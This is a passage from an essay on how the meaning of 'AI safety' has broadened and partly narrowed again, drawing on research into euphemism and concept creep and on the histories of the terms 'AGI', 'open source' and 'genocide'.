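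The best reply is that a field needs a word for its largest risk. Medicine covers every illness, but a health minister who wants to know how much research money goes to cancer needs the word "cancer". If a government announced that it spends £100 million a year on AI safety, and £2 million of that went to preventing extinction, a voter worried about extinction would have trouble asking for the smaller figure without a separate term for it. A community that ranks projects by the harm they prevent also needs the term, to compare work on extinction with work on bias.

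The comparison of the three communities also has a weakness. The one that follows the Safety Conception does best largely because Harding and Kirk-Giannini specify that it ranks projects by merit. A real funder with a broad definition might choose whatever was easiest to measure, and they say work on existing systems is much easier to assess. This could draw money away from work on preventing extinction even if that work deserved it more. Little would be lost if work on catastrophes has no greater merit, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini only suspect this.

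The reply shows that people need a second term, but that term doesn't have to be "AI safety". Critch and Christiano both suggested using "AI safety" broadly, with "AI existential safety" as one part of it, and researchers who used both terms could still go to the same conferences.

### Has the narrow meaning come back?

In the spring of 2026, Krueger wrote that "AI safety" was again shorthand for existential safety and that the vocabulary had "come full circle". But he pointed to the index of the *International AI Safety Report* as a sign that the phrase still covers more than that.

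Some writing from that year supports him. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used "AI safety advocates" for a movement whose wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Transformer contrasted "AI safety insiders" with ordinary people who dislike AI, and described the insiders' community as focused on existential risk. In September, even Torres, who is hostile to the field, wrote that "AI safety" and existential risk from superintelligence had "officially gone mainstream", treating the two as one subject.

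Researchers still use the phrase much more broadly. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) found no single concise definition among the participants, whose suggestions ranged from an autonomous car that never breaks the speed limit to "bad things do not happen". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) includes existential threats, but lists them last, and lists reliability under unfamiliar conditions first. Both came out before Krueger's post, but the 2026 complaint from safety engineers describes the same variety, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026) uses the international standard's broad definition.

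In these examples, writers use the narrow meaning when they describe people, such as advocates, insiders or a movement, and the broad one when they describe systems or research. An "AI safety advocate" in a newspaper is probably worried about extinction, but an "AI safety test" could be a test of almost anything. These are only a handful of documents, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

Journalists often used words other than "AI safety" for the danger itself. Chivers (2026) used "extinction" in the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* and quoted Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote about "AI doomsaying" and was more afraid of what people would do to one another with AI. "AI safety" may have come back as the name of a group of people without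 becoming the usual name for what they fear.

The popularity explanation fits this most easily, because it predicts that a word will recover once people are familiar with the idea behind it. The timing fits reasonably well. Krueger noticed the change about five months before Coxon resigned, but by then the press had been reporting warnings of extinction for almost three years.

Capture can explain the return of the extinction meaning only if some of the newcomers left, and there are signs that they did. Krueger's acquaintance who did "alignment" wanted nothing to do with "that crazy safety stuff", and the British institute changed "safety" in its name to "security". Political pressure could have encouraged them to leave, but it can't explain the change in meaning by itself, since attacking "safety" as "woke" should make people think of bias rather than extinction. Christiano expects people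 who never agreed on a definition to keep using a word differently, which fits the present mix of meanings but doesn't explain why the extinction meaning became more common again.

The most likely explanation is that the idea became familiar while some of the people who had broadened the term "AI safety" stopped using it. If their dropping the term mattered a lot, its meaning could broaden again as soon as companies and governments wanted to go back to using it.

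## Whether renaming has held in other fields

A few names coined in other fields have kept a fixed meaning for decades, at least among specialists. But the pressures that changed the meaning of "AI safety" could act on any name that replaced it, and research on how words for unpleasant things change gives some reason to think a new name would not keep its meaning either.

### The euphemism treadmill

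In a 1994 New York Times article, *The Game of the Name*, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker wrote that people invent a polite word for something distasteful, the word picks up the bad associations of the thing itself, and then they need another. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", which had once meant any care of the body, and "toilet" gave way to "bathroom" and "rest room". Pinker called this the "euphemism treadmill" and concluded that "concepts, not words, are in charge". Sharon Henderson Taylor had described a "euphemism cycle" in 1974, according to Wiktionary's entry for *euphemism treadmill*.

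The linguist Kate Burridge, in *Euphemism and Language Change*, gives many examples of words whose meanings have worsened. "Senile" once meant only "belonging to old age", and in the 1820s Charles Lamb could praise someone's "green and vigorous senility". "Geriatric" started as a neutral word in the 1920s and was an insult by the 1960s. English words for smells also get worse with age. "Stench" and "stink" are the oldest and the foulest, while "aroma" is recent and still pleasant.

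Some euphemisms remain polite after centuries of use, such as "pass away", which dates from the 14th century, and "elderly", which dates from the early 1600s. One group of psychologists thinks familiarity protects such phrases, because people stop noticing them. Burridge replies that a phrase has to survive for a long time before it can become familiar, and admits that the lifespan of some euphemisms is a mystery.

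In 2022, Soares used Pinker's treadmill image when he complained that "alignment" was sliding backwards on "the semantic treadmill", but he was describing a different process. Pinker described how a polite word comes to sound as bad as the thing it refers to. "AI safety" instead came to be applied to milder dangers. If it had followed Pinker's pattern, people would have started to associate it with extinction, and those who had adopted it as a euphemism would still have conveyed their meaning. The partial return of the extinction meaning by 2026 looks more like what Pinker described.

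A name meant to sound bad is at little risk from this treadmill, because it was never polite. But Burridge also describes a process that does threaten such names, which linguists call routinization. Striking expressions become ordinary through use, so insults stop hurting and swearwords lose their force. The same happens to wording that people choose because it jars, such as "she" for a person of either sex. Someone who sees "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes" every morning will probably stop being startled by the name, though they will still know what it means.

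Harsh words can also become pleasant. "Shrewd" once meant wicked, and Grammarphobia's *On the euphemism treadmill* (2026) adds that "nice" meant foolish. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) compared words' associations in the 1910s and the 2000s. About 75% of the words had gained negative associations and about half had gained positive ones, with some gaining both. "Terrific", which used to mean terrifying, had the largest positive gain. Words seem more likely to gain negative associations than positive ones, which favours a name meant to alarm, but "terrific" shows that an alarming word can still become pleasant.

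### Concept creep

"Concept creep" is closer to what happened to "AI safety" than the euphemism treadmill is, because it concerns what people apply a word to rather than how the word makes them feel.

Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, argued that psychologists had stretched many of their words for harm in two directions. "Horizontal" creep extends a word to new kinds of harm, and "vertical" creep extends it to milder ones. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, give the example of bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression between children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word later spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

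In these terms, "AI safety" crept horizontally when people extended it to biased hiring software. "Catastrophic risk" crept mostly vertically, to smaller disasters.

Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, tested the idea on about 826,000 abstracts of psychology articles, covering 1970 to 2017. They looked at five concepts and usually sampled 50 sentences about each from a given decade. A computer turned the words around the concept into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. For each pair of sentences, with vectors **u** and **v**, they then calculated the similarity:

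cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

This equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and falls as the contexts become less alike. If everyone who writes about addiction discusses heroin, the average similarity is high. It drops when some start to discuss video games, which means the concept has become broader.

The meanings of "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" broadened from the 1990s, but those of "trauma" and "prejudice" hardly changed. "Bullying" broadened between the 1990s and the 2000s, then narrowed in the 2010s. The changes were less clear in a collection of general American texts. This broadening, known as concept creep, is common, but it doesn't happen to every word for harm, and it can reverse.

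*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) acknowledges that the evidence for vertical creep is also mixed. *The semantic inflation of “trauma” in psychology*, by Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, found that psychologists had come to use "trauma" in less severe contexts. Xiao, Baes and colleagues expected the same of "anxiety" and "depression" in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* (2023). They scored the words within five places of each term for how unpleasant and intense they were, but the scores rose in both academic and general writing, possibly because people increasingly wrote about anxiety and depression as medical conditions.

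Xiao and colleagues also report earlier findings that the growing use of "trauma" helped to broaden its meaning. This fits the view that names lose precision as they become popular.

Concept creep is a bigger problem than the treadmill for anyone choosing an alarming name. "Abuse" and "trauma" already sounded bad, but people stretched their meanings anyway. Sounding bad may even have encouraged this, because a strong word makes a complaint harder to ignore. Someone who calls a parent's neglect "abuse", for example, is telling others that they should act.

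Nobody controlled the meaning of most of these words. Psychiatric diagnosis is the closest to an exception, because the American Psychiatric Association publishes a manual with written criteria. Haslam and colleagues describe an analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions. It found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, despite many complaints that psychiatrists were turning ordinary life into illness. Some diagnoses did widen, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the manual also added new disorders. Written criteria seem to have slowed the widening of meanings, although the people who wrote the criteria could still change them.

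### "Artificial general intelligence": no keeper

"Artificial intelligence" lost its original meaning. The field's founders wanted to build a thinking machine comparable to a human, but by the 1970s and 1980s most researchers had moved on to narrower problems and kept the name. In his online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), the AI researcher Pei Wang writes that many in his field see "AGI" as the original "AI" with a "G" added to separate their work from the problem-specific projects that had "co-opted" the old label. The word "existential" later served much the same purpose in "AI existential safety".

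Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says that he popularised the name but didn't invent it. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this would annoy people who worked on narrower systems, which were real too. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he preferred it to "strong AI". That term implied that the chess champion Deep Blue was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about minds.

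He learned years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, one of its first known uses. Gubrud's paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warned that such AI and molecular manufacturing could start a new arms race, though few people noticed.

In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel acknowledged that a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's. Many researchers already had similar ambitions but hid them to protect their reputations. To bring them together, he kept his AGI conferences open to every approach.

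That was a good way to build a field, but it left nobody with the authority to say what didn't count as AGI. Wang recalls that the around 40 researchers at the first workshop, in 2006, didn't agree on a definition. Six years later, Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the field's foundations, still defined the term "roughly speaking", as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. Goertzel has admitted that no real system can be completely general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

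Several definitions now compete:

- AGI can solve every problem that humans can. Wang says that this is the most intuitive reading, and the one that makes large language models look like the right path.
- AGI can solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model that nobody could actually run.
- AGI can *try* to solve any problem that it can represent, even if it fails. Wang's own system, NARS, fits this one.
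- AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to the charter that OpenAI published in 2018.

OpenAI's definition of AGI could include a collection of separate programs that each did one job very well, which is the kind of AI that Goertzel was trying to distinguish from his own. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also tied AGI, in their contract, to about $100 billion in profits. The next year the companies agreed that, under that contract, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

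Outside such contracts, people can use the term as they like. Wang complains that many treat "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing. Some researchers say AGI has already arrived. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reported in 2026 that academics still had not agreed on what would qualify.

As companies began to describe AGI as close, some switched to "superintelligence", the older word for AI far beyond human ability. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was turning its aim towards superintelligence, and that summer Meta named its new research group Meta Superintelligence Labs. The meaning of "superintelligence" has blurred too. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website, uses "superintelligence", "AGI" and "strong AI" interchangeably for an intellect that greatly exceeds human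 abilities, although Goertzel's definition of AGI required only breadth.

He did get most of what he wanted. The name made an embarrassing ambition respectable, and it still suggests a machine with many abilities. In the same 2013 interview, he advised MIRI to do something similar for "Friendly AI", which he thought was unlikely to catch on. He suggested describing the problem more broadly, as improving the odds that the world stays "reasonably acceptable" as AI advances, to draw in people from other fields. Muehlhauser agreed that "Friendly AI" was a poor name but said he objected even more strongly to "Safe AI".

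### "Open source": a definition and a referee

Software developers had a similar problem with the word "free". From the 1980s, campaigners used "free software" for programs that anyone could study, change and share, but newcomers kept thinking it meant software that cost nothing. In February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would publish its web browser's code, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute proposed "open source". She wanted a name that businesses and beginners would understand.

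Within weeks, Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond founded the Open Source Initiative to look after the term. They adapted an existing set of rules into a definition that now has ten conditions. For example, a licence must let people modify the program and pass it on, and it can't exclude particular uses. If a licence forbids genetic research, the program isn't open source, even if anyone can read the code. The organisation reviews licences and publishes a list of those that pass.

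The Open Source Initiative doesn't own the phrase "open source". It tried to register it as a trademark but gave up in 1999 because the words were too descriptive. Its authority depends on programmers, companies and governments choosing to consult its list of approved licenses.

Companies with restrictive licences often call their software "source-available" rather than "open source". In 2018 the database company MongoDB wrote a licence requiring anyone who sold its software as an online service to publish the code of the systems around it too. MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence, but withdrew the request after strong opposition. Elastic, which makes search software, adopted the same licence in 2021. When it added an approved licence in 2024, its founder announced that the software was "open source, again", acknowledging that it had not been for three years.

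The public uses "open source" more loosely than its definition allows. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, has long complained that people take the term to mean only that they can look at the code. The words suggest that meaning, and most people never read the definition.

In July 2023 Meta released a language model, Llama 2, and called it open source. But the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it banned using the model to improve rival language models. The Open Source Initiative said the licence was not open source, but Meta kept using the phrase.

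The old definition also didn't say what the "source" of an AI model is. A programmer needs the code to change an ordinary program, but changing a language model requires its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and may require the training data. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. It requires developers to release the code and the weights, and to describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but they don't have to release all the data.

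Meta disagreed with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and said that there was no single one. Some free software campaigners thought the definition was too weak, because nobody can fully study a model without its training data. Many people now avoid the argument by using "open-weight" for a model that anyone can download. The Initiative had settled disputes over "open source" effectively while everyone agreed what source code was, but it had much less authority when it had to extend the term to AI.

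### "Genocide": a treaty

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, wanted a word that would help make the destruction of a people an international crime. In 1933 he proposed two offences, "barbarity" and "vandalism", but governments did not take them up. In his 1944 book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* he combined the Greek *genos* (race or tribe) with the Latin ending for killing. "Genocide" was meant to sound terrible, but it also resembled "homicide", so diplomats could use it in speeches and treaties, where "notkilleveryoneism" would be much harder to use.

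Lemkin used "genocide" broadly, to mean a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, which could include its language, culture and economy as well as its members. The Genocide Convention, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948, is narrower. It lists five kinds of act, including killing and preventing births, and requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Its drafters dropped most of what Lemkin had said about culture and left out political groups, which a United Nations resolution had included two years earlier.

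The treaty's definition has not changed since. The founding documents of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals copied it in the 1990s, as did the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Judges still have to interpret it, and in 1998 the Rwanda tribunal ruled that rape could be an act of genocide. Some countries have broader laws, such as France's, which covers groups defined by any arbitrary criterion. But changing the international definition would take the agreement of many governments, whereas California's legislators could halve their threshold for "catastrophic risk" within a few months.

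Most people use "genocide" for any enormous massacre. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979, and people usually call all of these deaths "the Cambodian genocide". In 2018, a UN-backed tribunal convicted two of the regime's leaders of genocide, but only for crimes against the Vietnamese and, in one leader's case, the Cham, a mostly Muslim minority. Most of the dead were from the Khmer majority, and the court treated crimes against them as other offenses, such as crimes against humanity.

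Others have revived part of Lemkin's wider idea of genocide by adding an adjective to the word. In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission described the country's residential schools for Indigenous children as part of a policy of "cultural genocide".

Officials may also avoid a word because it has a fixed meaning with legal duties attached. During the killings in Rwanda in 1994, the US government worried that saying "genocide" would put it under pressure to intervene. For weeks, its spokespeople would say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred.

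### Keepers and their limits

"Open source" and "genocide" suggest that a coined name can keep a precise meaning for decades if an institution applies a written definition and people have a reason to care about its rulings. "AGI" had no such institution, and its meaning became less precise. But these are three famous cases out of thousands of coinages, and they differ in too many other ways to prove that the institution made the difference. A software licence is easier to check than a machine's intelligence, and "genocide" had the support of governments that had just seen the Holocaust.

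Even in the two successful cases, the precise meaning held mainly among people who needed it for their work, such as judges and software lawyers. Lemkin also had to accept a narrower definition than his own to get the treaty.
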